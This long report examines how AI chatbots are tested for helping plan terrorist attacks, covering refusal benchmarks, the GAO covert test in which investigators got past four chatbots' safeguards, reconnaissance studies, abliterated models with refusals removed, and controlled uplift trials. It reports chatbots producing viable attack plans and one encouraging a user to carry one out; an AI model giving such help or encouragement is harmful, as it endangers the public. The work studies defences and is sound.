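Developers also run refusal tests and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to a GNET analysis (2026), developers' risk frameworks concentrate on catastrophic dangers, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, high-yield explosives and cyber attacks, and give too little attention to terrorism. An attack on a building with ordinary tools could fall outside all these categories. Hadley objects that developers measure safety privately, against standards they set themselves, and have no obligation to publish what they find. His organisation has a stake in the case for outside benchmarks, but a company's refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the prompts and the grading rule.

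IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the US Government Accountability Office's covert test by replaying the requests behind 325 of the answers on its newer GPT-6 Astra model. The company said the new model generally refused more and offered safer alternatives. The government's report did not independently verify this. Even if it is accurate, replaying old requests is an easier test than the original, because a human investigator would have changed approach after a new refusal.

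OpenAI has also cited too few refusals as a reason to hold back a model. One of its executives told British MPs that GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release the company scrapped, "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. The decision suggests the company takes its internal results seriously. But outsiders don't have the test behind the remark, so they can't tell how the model would compare with others on a public benchmark.

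Public scores vary widely with the choice of prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists results from tests run at Stanford University, including two collections of harmful requests, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench. Grok-4 scored 0.92 out of 1 on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.40 on HarmBench. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.98 and 0.47, and GPT-5 scored 1.00 and 0.98. Every model in the table did well on SimpleSafetyTests, the easier of the two, so a developer that published only that result would look as safe as its competitors.

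An overall average can also mislead. Grok-4 averaged 0.84 because the Stanford tests also include one for social bias and one, XSTest, that checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) shows that the same model averaged 0.40 on AIR-Bench, a broader Stanford benchmark, while GPT-5 averaged 0.93. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the two tables. XSTest is still a useful addition to any refusal test, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a list of harmful prompts but be useless.

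### Willingness is not uplift

A refusal rate measures how often a model refuses to answer. The answers it does give may still be wrong, as in Lukošiūtė and Swanda's cyber tests.

Grading answers by severity partly corrects for this, but it combines willingness and capability in a single number. In the July benchmark, Falcon3, a family of small open-weight models from Abu Dhabi, ranked alongside Claude as the safest. Falcon3 may have strong safeguards, or it may lack the knowledge to give much usable help, and the rating doesn't show which. Hadley himself recommends measuring willingness and uplift separately, because a model that agrees to help but answers badly needs a different remedy from one that refuses reliably.

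His team did more than count refusals. For each prompt, they used software to run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could find in a comparable time. They then graded the difference between those findings and the model's answer. On this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine of them produced technically accurate operational content. This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate, and it addresses the objection about public information.

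It still compares two texts, not what people manage to do with them. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that faster access to information was unlikely to make an attack more successful. Hadley concedes that a determined person will eventually find most of the information, but argues that models add speed, ease and something like a coach. Coaching takes place over a long conversation, so a test that stops after one answer can't show whether it helps.

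Refusal tests are more informative about limits, since a model that reliably refuses a request gives the user no direct help with it. But a high refusal rate on single attempts does not make a model reliable. Suppose a model refuses 89% of requests and a user makes ten. If the refusals were independent, the chance of at least one answer would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. The true chance is likely to be lower, because a model that declines one request will probably decline a similar one, but it would still be well above the 11% that a single-shot test suggests.

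Users can also switch to another model, so even if one product scores well, an attacker may still get help elsewhere. Tech Against Terrorism's second edition, in October 2026, covered many more of the alternatives. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that the researchers put 627 questions to 162 models and ranked 134 of them. Only two passed, both from Anthropic, and 41 gave at least four answers that an attacker could use without further information. If each model received every question, four answers would be 0.6% of the total, so a model could refuse more than 99% of requests and still be among the 41.

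## The covert test by the US Government Accountability Office

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, posed as ordinary users of four popular chatbots. Unlike Tech Against Terrorism's researchers, who moved on after one answer even when the model refused, they kept questioning each chatbot. They got usable information about an attack from each one in under 12 hours, then checked whether the plans could work. GAO describes the test in *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), dated 16 October 2026 and released on 18 November.

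### How GAO set up the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who now plans Senate hearings on the subject, requested the work. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), she asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and cause economic harm. GAO could answer that request by showing that such misuse is possible, and much of the later dispute is about whether the test also measured anything.

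The audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) says that GAO used surveys and web traffic data to pick four widely used American platforms: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all consumer models available in spring 2026. Because GAO chose platforms by popularity, the results are relevant to the tools most people have at hand, although an attacker could use others.

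After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios. In one, the attacker would use explosives to kill or injure many people, and in the other, the attacker would damage the electrical grid to hurt the economy. Investigators randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. The report presents each platform's results under a letter from A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

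Random assignment stopped the investigators from pairing a platform they thought weak with a scenario they thought easy, but it couldn't make the platforms comparable. GAO ran the experiment once per platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). If platform A gave more detail than platform C, the cause could be the platform, the scenario or luck.

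The companies did not know about the test while it was under way, so they could not prepare for it, and the investigators tested the whole product as customers get it, including any account monitoring. This is an advantage over the tests that developers run themselves.

### What the investigators obtained

GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms at some point. These included refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, and GAO reports that investigators got around them with common techniques. It withheld the prompts so that nobody could copy them.

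Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* says that both platforms in the explosive scenario refused at first. In the grid scenario, one platform refused part of the request before supplying it, and both later deleted some of what they had provided. IBTimes UK reports that the auditors could not determine whether deletions from the chat histories were safety measures or errors. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended.

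Those late reactions did not change the result, because the investigators already had the information. They might matter more against a real attacker, who still has to obtain materials and reach the site after planning. A company that notices a suspicious account during that time could alert the police. Deleting text from a chat history seems less useful, because the user may have copied it.

The platforms gave information on targets, locations, timing and methods, though not every platform covered all of these. FedScoop reports that all four suggested a location but only three suggested a time, one of them just a season. It also says the two grid plans used the same method, but GAO's table lists a different method for each. The grid scenario therefore produced two different plans, each obtained once, so neither confirms the other.

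GAO writes that each platform generated its attack plan in less than 12 hours, but MeriTalk reports that the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. Senator Hassan said that a terrorist can log on and leave within 12 hours with a concrete playbook. The test doesn't show this, because the people who logged on were professional investigators who contributed some of the content.

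GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Ordinary users might not have done as well as GAO's investigators, even though the investigators looked like ordinary users to the companies. A novice might give up after the first few refusals or fail to see which answers belong together, while someone with relevant training might be faster than GAO's team. GAO did only one run per platform, with one kind of user, so the test can't show how much results would vary between users.

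### How GAO checked the plans

Analysts at the Center for Internet Security also bypassed the safeguards of popular platforms but, unlike GAO, did not test whether the information they obtained would work. GAO checked viability through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

The investigators consulted the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad about the explosive scenario. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that the commander confirmed the device would detonate. Experts also told GAO that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop. Investigators visited sites to compare them with the platforms' descriptions.

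GAO changed some verification steps for safety and left some instructions untested, IBTimes UK reports. The agency stressed that it had assessed whether the information could help with planning, not whether an attack would succeed. It called the plans "largely viable" and said that success would depend on circumstances beyond the information supplied.

An expert who confirms that a device would work, or that damage to equipment would disrupt supply, is judging the endpoint action, the step that directly causes the harm. An attacker would first have to acquire materials without attracting notice, reach the target, and avoid interruption on the way. GAO looked at some of these earlier steps during its site visits, but it did not estimate the probability of interruption or of neutralisation, so P_E can't be calculated from its findings. As Matter warns, a credible scenario covers the adversary's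 whole mission.

This gap matters most at well-guarded sites, where the protection system is designed to stop an intruder before the endpoint action. Where no guards are close enough to respond, judging the endpoint action comes closer to judging the whole attack.

FedScoop quotes GAO's conclusion that malicious actors who carried out the plans could have caused grave harm. That seems fair if "could" means only that harm was possible. The verification rules out that the chatbots produced confident nonsense, but it doesn't establish how often attempts would succeed.

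The viability ratings are also opinions, and press accounts mention only one commander who assessed the explosive plans. A second specialist, working separately and without knowing where the plans came from, might have agreed entirely or might have objected to steps that the first accepted. Without several raters, there is no way to tell how much the ratings would vary.

### Which errors the investigators found

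Some of the platforms' information was wrong. IBTimes UK reports that one proposed date did not match any scheduled event, some maps were inaccurate, and some responses overlooked physical barriers. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) adds that one platform put roads in the wrong place.

Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had some minor problems but that the explosive plans were "free of hallucinations", meaning invented facts. However, the mistaken date must have come from one of the explosive plans, because only two platforms gave an exact date, by FedScoop's count, and ABC News attributes specific dates to both platforms in the explosive scenario. Walsh was probably referring to the technical instructions, the part the bomb squad commander checked.

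If so, the reported mistakes all concerned particular places and dates. The general technical content passed expert review. A model could plausibly be better at general principles, since they appear in many documents, while the layout of one site appears in few, some of them out of date. Four plans are far too few to establish a pattern, but such a pattern would matter for physical security, which depends heavily on the details of a site.

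These errors offer little reassurance, because GAO found them and still judged the plans largely viable. An attacker might fail by trusting a bad map, or risk being noticed by going to check it. The test doesn't show how often either would happen.

### What four successes in four trials can show

GAO succeeded on every platform it tried, which sounds close to a certainty. The arithmetic is less impressive. If the true chance of success in a trial is p, and the trials are independent, then the chance of four successes in four trials is p⁴:

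| True success rate p | Chance of four successes in four trials |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 2.6% |

If the true success rate is p, the chance of four successes in four attempts is p⁴. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the value of p at which that chance is 2.5%, which is about 0.40. Four out of four is therefore consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 100%.

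Even this interval depends on treating the four trials as repeats of one experiment, but they involved four models with different safeguards, and two scenarios. For any single platform, GAO has one success in one trial, and the same method gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%. Investigators could easily succeed on all four platforms even if one were much harder to misuse than the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they would succeed 95% of the time on three of the platforms and only 30% of the time on the fourth. They would still succeed on all four about a quarter of the time, since 0.95³ × 0.3 ≈ 0.26.

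Anthropic, which makes Claude, pointed out in its response that the sample was small. According to MeriTalk, GAO agreed that the tests captured one point in time, involved too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms.

Given that concession, GAO's test cannot show how often an attempt would work or which chatbot is safest. It still supports the claim that these safeguards can fail, because a single success is enough to show that. According to CBS News, Anthropic does not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. Walsh's broader conclusion, that the companies do not fully control their products, does not require a larger sample either.

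Even a success rate at the bottom of the interval wouldn't be very reassuring, because an attacker can try again and learn from a failure. At 40% per attempt, an attacker who made three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 78% of the time.

### "Hours, rather than weeks or months"

In its most quoted finding, GAO says the platforms turned information that wasn't new into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This is the argument about synthesis again, that the model helped by putting public facts together.

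Anthropic objected that GAO had not measured uplift, the gain over what the same person could have done without a model, because its test had no baseline. According to IBTimes UK, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the investigation's scope.

GAO timed the work with the platforms, which took "hours", but "weeks or months" is an estimate because nobody timed the same work without them. CBS News quotes a fuller, more tentative wording, which refers to plans that "could have taken weeks or months".

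The size of the claimed saving depends almost entirely on this estimate. If the work took 12 hours with a chatbot and would otherwise have filled two 40-hour weeks, the chatbot made it nearly seven times as fast. If it would have filled three months, the factor is over forty. If a competent researcher with a search engine could have done it in 20 hours, the saving is only 40%, and the test provides no evidence for choosing between these cases.

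GAO's figure is also hard to compare with "weeks or months" because it refers to hours of testing, while that phrase suggests time on a calendar. Someone who spends one three-hour evening a week on a plan will have worked for 12 hours after a month.

A real attacker might need more or less than 12 hours. The investigators brought their own experience and used outside sources, which may have saved time, and a real attacker who wanted to catch the errors would have to spend more time checking the plan. But the investigators also lost time to refusals that a more compliant model would not have given.

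GAO also said, in a comparison that has attracted less attention, that the platforms could suggest ideas or methods that basic research would not readily turn up. If true, this would be more serious than saving time, because it could change what an attacker attempts and not only how soon. Like the comparison on speed, this one lacks evidence of what someone doing basic research would have found.

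The test could have included a simple control group. A second set of investigators with similar experience could have worked on the same two scenarios for the same number of hours, using only a search engine. Experts could then have rated all the plans without knowing which group produced each one. Even a few teams in each group would have given a rough idea of the difference.

My reading of GAO's evidence would be overcautious if it treated the speed claim as baseless.

 

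The chatbots probably saved the investigators some time, since language models sort and combine documents quickly. It is unclear how much time they saved, or whether planning was the step that would have held an attacker back. Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the store for its user. He expects this to change as models act more on their own, and compared today's chatbots to a travel agent who can plan a holiday but not yet book it.

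### Which details came from the model

OpenAI's main objection, according to IBTimes UK, was that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what came from the investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis. The company also said that ChatGPT had refused many requests or offered safer responses. GAO referred OpenAI to further information in its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

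That reply settles whether ChatGPT gave harmful help, but not how much of the finished plan depended on that help. GAO could fairly argue that a mixed plan is realistic, because a real attacker would also combine a chatbot's answers with other sources. But if the investigators supplied the parts that made a plan viable, a less experienced user with the same chatbot would have produced a worse plan. A record of where each element of each plan came from would answer the question most clearly, and GAO might reasonably share it with the companies but not the public.

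The companies' own counts show that the same conversations can be judged very differently. In a video interview produced by GAO, Walsh described the agency's discussions with one company about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. According to FedScoop, the company's representatives said that a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections towards something less harmful. The company was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses. OpenAI said that three of its responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, the failure rate was 0.9%.

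OpenAI counted responses, whereas GAO checked whether an investigator got the information he wanted. A company could therefore conclude from this test that its safeguards worked more than 99% of the time, while GAO concluded that a safeguard had failed, and both can be correct. GAO's measure is the relevant one for someone planning an attack, because refusals only delay them. Walsh made much the same point, remarking that the company was almost showing off its safeguards even though the investigators had got the information they were after.

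If the three responses held the critical information, blocking them would have spoiled the plan. If the plan drew mainly on the other 322, which OpenAI considers acceptable, the weakness lies in OpenAI's policies as much as in the model's failure to follow them. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse when the context points to illicit intent, even if the same information would be fine in another context. Walsh doubts that current technology can work out why someone is asking a question. Hadley's benchmark somewhat supports this doubt, since models complied far more often when the stated purpose was benign.

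### The companies' later improvements

All four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring. *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (Tom's Guide, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the test used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since made considerable safety improvements, including in its GPT-6 family of models. Google also said that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic described additional protections. SpaceXAI, which operates Grok, said that it had improved every layer of its technology and that its models now refuse requests with harmful intent even when the user hides it.

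OpenAI offered the most specific evidence. FedScoop reports that when the company replayed GAO's requests, GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts that had led to the three failures. This suggests that OpenAI fixed the faults it knew about, but a replay doesn't test how the new model would respond to an investigator who adapts their requests.

GAO acknowledges that the companies will keep refining their safeguards, but it calls the technology potentially dangerous "in its current state". The tests were about six months old when the report was published, so they describe the technology as it was in spring. GAO did not test the newer versions, and OpenAI's replay has not been independently checked. The improvements the companies claim are therefore plausible, but they will remain unproven until someone repeats the investigation on current models.

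SpaceXAI also said that it applies different moderation to different users, and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry a lower risk than free or foreign ones. Payment does make a user easier to trace, which is some reason for lighter moderation. But an attacker inside the United States could open the same kind of account, and GAO's scenarios were about attacks in American cities. If the paid accounts did get lighter moderation, the result may overstate what a free user could obtain from Grok, but it is still a fair test of what a paying user could obtain.

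Anthropic told GAO that it designs its safeguards on the assumption that any single one can fail, according to FedScoop. A covert test can show that a user got past the safeguards that act during a conversation. GAO's test is less informative about those that act afterwards, such as human review of suspicious accounts, because the investigators stopped once they had a plan, before the stages where such a review might catch a real attacker.

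Anthropic also said that it could not verify the findings, and asked for enough detail to reproduce them and strengthen its safeguards. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. GAO debated internally whether to publish at all, and withholding the prompts was a sensible condition for publishing. But outside researchers who repeat the test will have to write new prompts for newer models, and if their results differ, it will be hard to tell whether the prompts or the models were responsible.

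## Studies of infrastructure reconnaissance and of models without safeguards

The mistakes that GAO found in the chatbots' plans were mostly about particular places, such as putting roads in the wrong position or leaving out barriers. Reconnaissance is how attackers learn such details, and a few researchers have studied how much AI helps with it. Others have examined models that no longer refuse requests, to see how much help safeguards normally block.

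### Why evaluators study reconnaissance separately

Much of what an attacker wants to know about a physical asset is already public, but no single source has all of it. Kappler (2025), in *OSINT*, argues that open-source intelligence, drawn from openly available sources such as social media, satellite imagery and public records, increasingly lets violent extremists do surveillance and targeting that once only national militaries could do.

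A model could help someone find these facts faster, combine facts from different sources, or explain to an untrained person what an image shows. Evaluators can measure the first kind of help by timing people. To measure the other two, they need a correct answer to compare with. Reconnaissance is easier to study in this respect than most stages of an attack, because the site's owner knows the answer. Graders can mark a description of a site right or wrong without guessing whether an attack would succeed.

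Refusal tests are a poor measure of whether a model helps with reconnaissance, because many reconnaissance questions look innocent on their own. A model could decline every openly harmful request and still answer most of these questions.

Attackers who do reconnaissance from home are also less likely to be seen near the site. This could help them even if they learn nothing new, because they have to prepare without alerting the authorities.

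### The Center for Internet Security's tests

Between August and December 2025, analysts at the Center for Internet Security tested whether three popular platforms would give information about attacks on critical infrastructure, explosive devices, the targeting of law enforcement and weaknesses at the US border. Only part of this testing concerned reconnaissance. All three platforms gave detailed information on every topic, though the analysts judged that ordinary research would probably have found it too.

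The Center for Internet Security's press release, *CIS Report Warns* (2026), puts more weight on convenience. It says the models organised and clarified material that had previously required "hours of specialized research", a much smaller saving than the "weeks or months" in GAO's report. The two estimates don't strictly conflict, because the tasks were different and neither organisation timed anyone working without a model. But if the models save only hours of research, that would seldom decide whether an attack goes ahead.

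The analysts attach "moderate confidence" to two forecasts, but not to their judgement that the information was public. They forecast that malicious actors are highly likely to make more use of generative AI, and that developers are unlikely to improve safeguards much without making their products less useful for legitimate purposes. The tests showed that safeguards on three platforms failed in late 2025, which is weak evidence of how good safeguards could become and even weaker evidence of what attackers will choose to do.

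A follow-up, the Center for Internet Security's *An Examination of AI-Enabled Threats to Event and Stadium Security* (2026), describes tests on three platforms in February and March 2026, covering stadiums, large events and nearby infrastructure. The analysts again judged that the information was probably available through ordinary research, and they repeated both forecasts with the same confidence. The second round is further evidence that testers can get specific information out of popular chatbots. It is no better than the first as evidence about uplift, because both relied on the analysts' judgement of what ordinary research would find.

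### NCITE's reconnaissance study

A study from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, came closer to a comparison. Elle Ward, Austin Doctor and Ryan Vilter examined how people with different levels of technical skill could use free mapping tools, public datasets and generative AI to gather information on critical infrastructure and plan attacks on it. The study appeared on Tearline, an unclassified research platform sponsored by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

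*Plotting an Attack on Infrastructure Used to Require a Team* (2026), an announcement from the University of Nebraska at Omaha, reports that low-skill users could identify basic characteristics of a facility with free satellite imagery alone. When the same users also had generative AI, they drew more sophisticated conclusions and produced more advanced planning scenarios than people without specialised training normally would.

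The announcement does not include results for more skilled users, the number of users, or the scoring method. Results for skilled users would help show whether the tool helps novices and specialists equally or lets novices do specialists' work, which is a different problem. It is also unclear whether the "users" were recruited participants, since researchers sometimes work through what a hypothetical person of a given skill could do. An NCITE outline of a project on geospatial technology, with Doctor among its researchers, proposed scenario analysis and an expert workshop rather than a controlled trial.

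According to the announcement, the study only partly separates the model's contribution from that of the other tools. Comparing imagery alone with imagery plus AI goes further than GAO and the Center for Internet Security did, but someone who turns to the AI after studying the imagery might have noticed more on a second look anyway. The announcement also compares the sophistication of the users' conclusions with what one would "typically" expect. That baseline is an assumption about untrained people rather than a result from a group of them, and sophisticated conclusions can still be wrong.

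Even a careful experiment would have trouble dividing the credit, because the tools may work better together. Here are invented figures for the share of a facility's features that an untrained person identifies correctly:

| Other tools | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine only | 10% | 15% |
| Search engine and free imagery | 30% | 60% |

The model adds 5 percentage points for someone without imagery and 30 for someone with it. Imagery adds 20 points without the model and 45 with it. Together they add 50 points, 25 more than the sum of what each adds alone, and there is no way to calculate how much of that extra 25 is due to the model. A study with all four groups could at least measure this joint effect.

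Some of the change would have happened without language models. Doctor, Sin and colleagues (2026), in *Terrorist Exploitation of Geospatial Technologies and Related Threats to Homeland Security*, attribute falling barriers to open-source tools, cheap sensors, consumer drones and applications that use location data. The university's claim that planning "used to require a team" and now takes a laptop therefore describes the combined effect of many technologies. It also describes what groups could do, which may be far from what they actually do. *Lethal Adaptation or Overpriced Junk?* draws on interviews with 20 experts, who explain which groups use such technology by pointing to barriers to adoption and the group's own technical ability.

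### The demonstrations to Congress

At a closed session on 22 April 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, which funds NCITE, let members of the House of Representatives try models without safeguards. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reproduces a news report on the session. NCITE's researchers used American and foreign models and concealed the models' names. According to NCITE (2026), its students and the members of Congress entered requests about attacks and other violence, and the models gave detailed answers without refusing.

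NCITE divides models into three groups. "Censored" models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have safeguards. "Uncensored" models are less likely to refuse. "Abliterated" models have had their refusal mechanism deactivated. In research that NCITE shared with reporters at the session, users asked a censored and an abliterated model to plan the same attack on a public event. The censored model refused, while the abliterated model gave step-by-step instructions.

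This result is almost true by definition, since a model with its refusal mechanism deactivated should be expected not to refuse. It remains unclear whether the instructions were any good. The published accounts of the session mention no expert assessment of them, whereas GAO had at least asked specialists about its plans. The committee's chairman remarked that one model had answered him in under three seconds, but speed doesn't indicate the quality of the answer.

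It is fair, though, to judge the session as a demonstration. It gave lawmakers direct evidence that such models exist and are easy to get. It could also mislead them, because a layman can't easily tell whether a fluent plan would work.

NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations for all of Congress. Sam Hunter, an NCITE researcher, said some representatives had not seen such models before (NCITE, 2026). Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, called typing a request and seeing the reply "irreplaceable". One congressional aide obtained a plan and then asked the chatbot whether to carry it out, and the chatbot recommended doing so. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hunter says he worries more about this kind of encouragement than about the information, especially for someone with no other social contact. If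 he is right, unguarded models could affect an attacker's willingness to act as well as the plan. But the exchange doesn't show whether encouragement would influence someone with violent intentions, because the aide had none.

The number of such models has grown quickly. NPR reported in May that one hosting site listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. In September, NCITE reported a total of more than 5,000, up from none in 2023. The later total is lower, so the two organisations probably counted differently, and neither figure measures how many people use the models or for what. NPR also mentions legitimate uses, including security research and law enforcement agencies' simulations of possible attacks.

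When people run a model on their own computer, its developer can't review their conversations as it could on its own chatbot. NCITE goes further and says that nobody, including the police, can trace what they ask. That seems too strong, since police who seize the computer may find records on it.

### What a model knows and what it will answer

A comparison between guarded and unguarded models can do more than show that one refuses and the other doesn't. When a guarded model refuses, an evaluator can't tell whether it could have given a useful answer. The chance of getting useful help from one request is

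P(useful help) = P(answer) × P(useful, given an answer)

Safeguards mainly reduce how often a model complies with unsafe requests, which makes it harder to judge how much its answers would help an attacker. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with substantially more unsafe requests than unmodified models, which complied with an average of 19.2%. An expert grading the unmodified models would therefore have seen answers to about a fifth of the requests, probably the milder ones. With a model that doesn't refuse, the expert can grade answers to nearly all of them.

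Testing a model without safeguards can show whether the safeguards were withholding real help, but it can't establish uplift. If the model's answers are accurate and useful, the ease of removing the safeguards becomes a serious concern. If the answers are poor, the refusals provided much less protection than they seemed to.

The fairest comparison uses two versions of the same model, since answers from unrelated models could differ because of the models' knowledge rather than their safeguards. The news report on NCITE's comparison doesn't say whether its two models were related. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares guarded and abliterated models of the same lineage on the analysis of software flaws, and a study of physical security could use the same design. Tech Against Terrorism also tested its two altered models against their standard counterparts.

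*Guardrails Under Test* warns that removing refusal can degrade a model's performance and change its behaviour in other ways. A wrong answer from the altered model may result from that damage, so the test can underestimate the original model's knowledge. An enthusiastic reply to a violent plan could also be partly a side effect of removing refusal.

Outsiders can make this comparison most easily with open-weight models, which they can alter freely. Researchers have also removed the safeguards of a commercial model that its vendor still controlled, according to *Guardrails Under Test*, but developers can restrict or withdraw access to closed models. NPR, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, puts open-weight models less than a year behind the most advanced closed ones. Tests of an altered open-weight model may therefore understate how much information the newest closed models could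 provide, but they are good evidence of what users can already get from a model they run privately.

Removing a model's refusals probably makes less difference to reconnaissance than to requests for weapons. In Tech Against Terrorism's July benchmark, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. Removing refusals could therefore raise compliance by at most about 80 percentage points for explosives and about 33 for security and planning. Reconnaissance questions are likely to resemble the latter group, since many of them look harmless. A model running offline also has no current maps or records unless its user supplies them. An ordinary chatbot with web search may therefore be more useful for finding facts about a particular site than an offline model without safeguards.

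## Controlled trials with and without a model

Neither GAO nor the Center for Internet Security used a control group, so nobody knows how far their testers would have got without the chatbots. A randomised controlled trial can measure this. Researchers randomly assign people to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, and give everyone the same task and time limit. Graders who don't know who was in which group then mark the work. The difference between the groups' success rates is a direct estimate of U, the uplift.

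### How the design works

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot probably differ from people who don't. They may be more motivated or better with computers, and might have done well without it. Assigning people by chance evens out such differences on average, but in a small trial one group can still end up with most of the skilled participants.

Graders who know that a plan came from the model group may mark it up or down according to what they expect of AI. Hiding the group is harder with written plans than with physical results, because model-assisted text often has a recognisable style. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also warns that AI can raise scores through fluency or length alone. An editor could put all the plans into one standard format before grading. Researchers could then ask the graders to guess each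 plan's group, and if the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding has worked.

Some problems are specific to AI trials. People in the control group may secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the measured difference between groups, and a developer may update the model during the trial. The same guidelines recommend using one version of the model throughout and monitoring whether participants keep to their assigned tools. They also advise researchers to treat a single trial as evidence about the model, task and users tested, not about AI in general.

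### RAND's trial of attack planning

The closest template for testing plans against physical assets is a study of biological attacks. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise at RAND in which 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one also had language model A, and one also had language model B. Each team had seven weeks to write an operation plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member.

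Eight experts scored the plans, four for biological feasibility and four for operational feasibility. On their 9-point scale, 1 meant that a plan was unworkable and 9 that it was flawless. The experts scored each plan alone, discussed their disagreements, and scored it again. The main text doesn't mention hiding from them which teams had used a model. Mouton and colleagues then combined the average biological score B and the average operational score O into a viability score:

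V = √(B × O)

Viability is the geometric mean of the two scores, which lowers the result when one score is high and the other very low. Scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.0.

| Group | Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 4 | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and model A | 4 | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and model B | 4 | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
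| Either model | 8 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. No plan scored in the range that the experts called satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. Walsh (2024), discussing the study's limitations in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes a blunter version, that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor. A study of twelve teams is too small to support either statement. The published figures imply a 95% interval for the combined effect from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. The average plan scored about 3.4, so an improvement of 0.8 would be considerable.

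Mouton and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that their results could not rule out risk, and that the trial could detect only a change of about one point or more. They estimate that they would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect a difference of 0.22. That estimate looks low, since the required sample normally grows with the inverse square of the difference, which gives a factor of about 20.

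The operational scores are more relevant to physical security than the biological ones. Teams with model A scored 0.88 points higher on operational feasibility than the internet-only teams (p = 0.14), while teams with model B scored 0.25 points lower. Model A's higher score may well be due to chance, particularly as it is one of several comparisons, but a larger trial ought to check it.

Results from three extra teams suggest that the choice of people mattered more than the model. Two teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of 15, despite both teams having a model. The third team was skilled at getting around safeguards, and its plan scored highest. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model. However, only four experts scored that plan, without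 the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The study's findings about models are now mostly of historical interest because it tested those available in summer 2023. Model A refused many detailed questions, and teams found that checking model B's answers slowed them down. Newer models reason better, and many can search the web and carry out tasks themselves. The design is still useful if the next trial has far more teams.

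### Larger trials with newer models

Gupta and colleagues' trial of CBRN attack plans had 527 participants and found material uplift only in the radiological domain. At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether a model had helped, and another expert joined them if the experts' scores were far apart. The main text says that the researchers tried to balance the groups by experience with language models, but not that they assigned participants at random.

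In the chemical domain, the model gave no technical uplift, but the operational side of plans improved when participants used it to revise them. This improvement might not have shown up in a single overall score. Operational ratings cover matters such as whether security forces would stop the attacker, so they come closest to what a test of physical security would measure.

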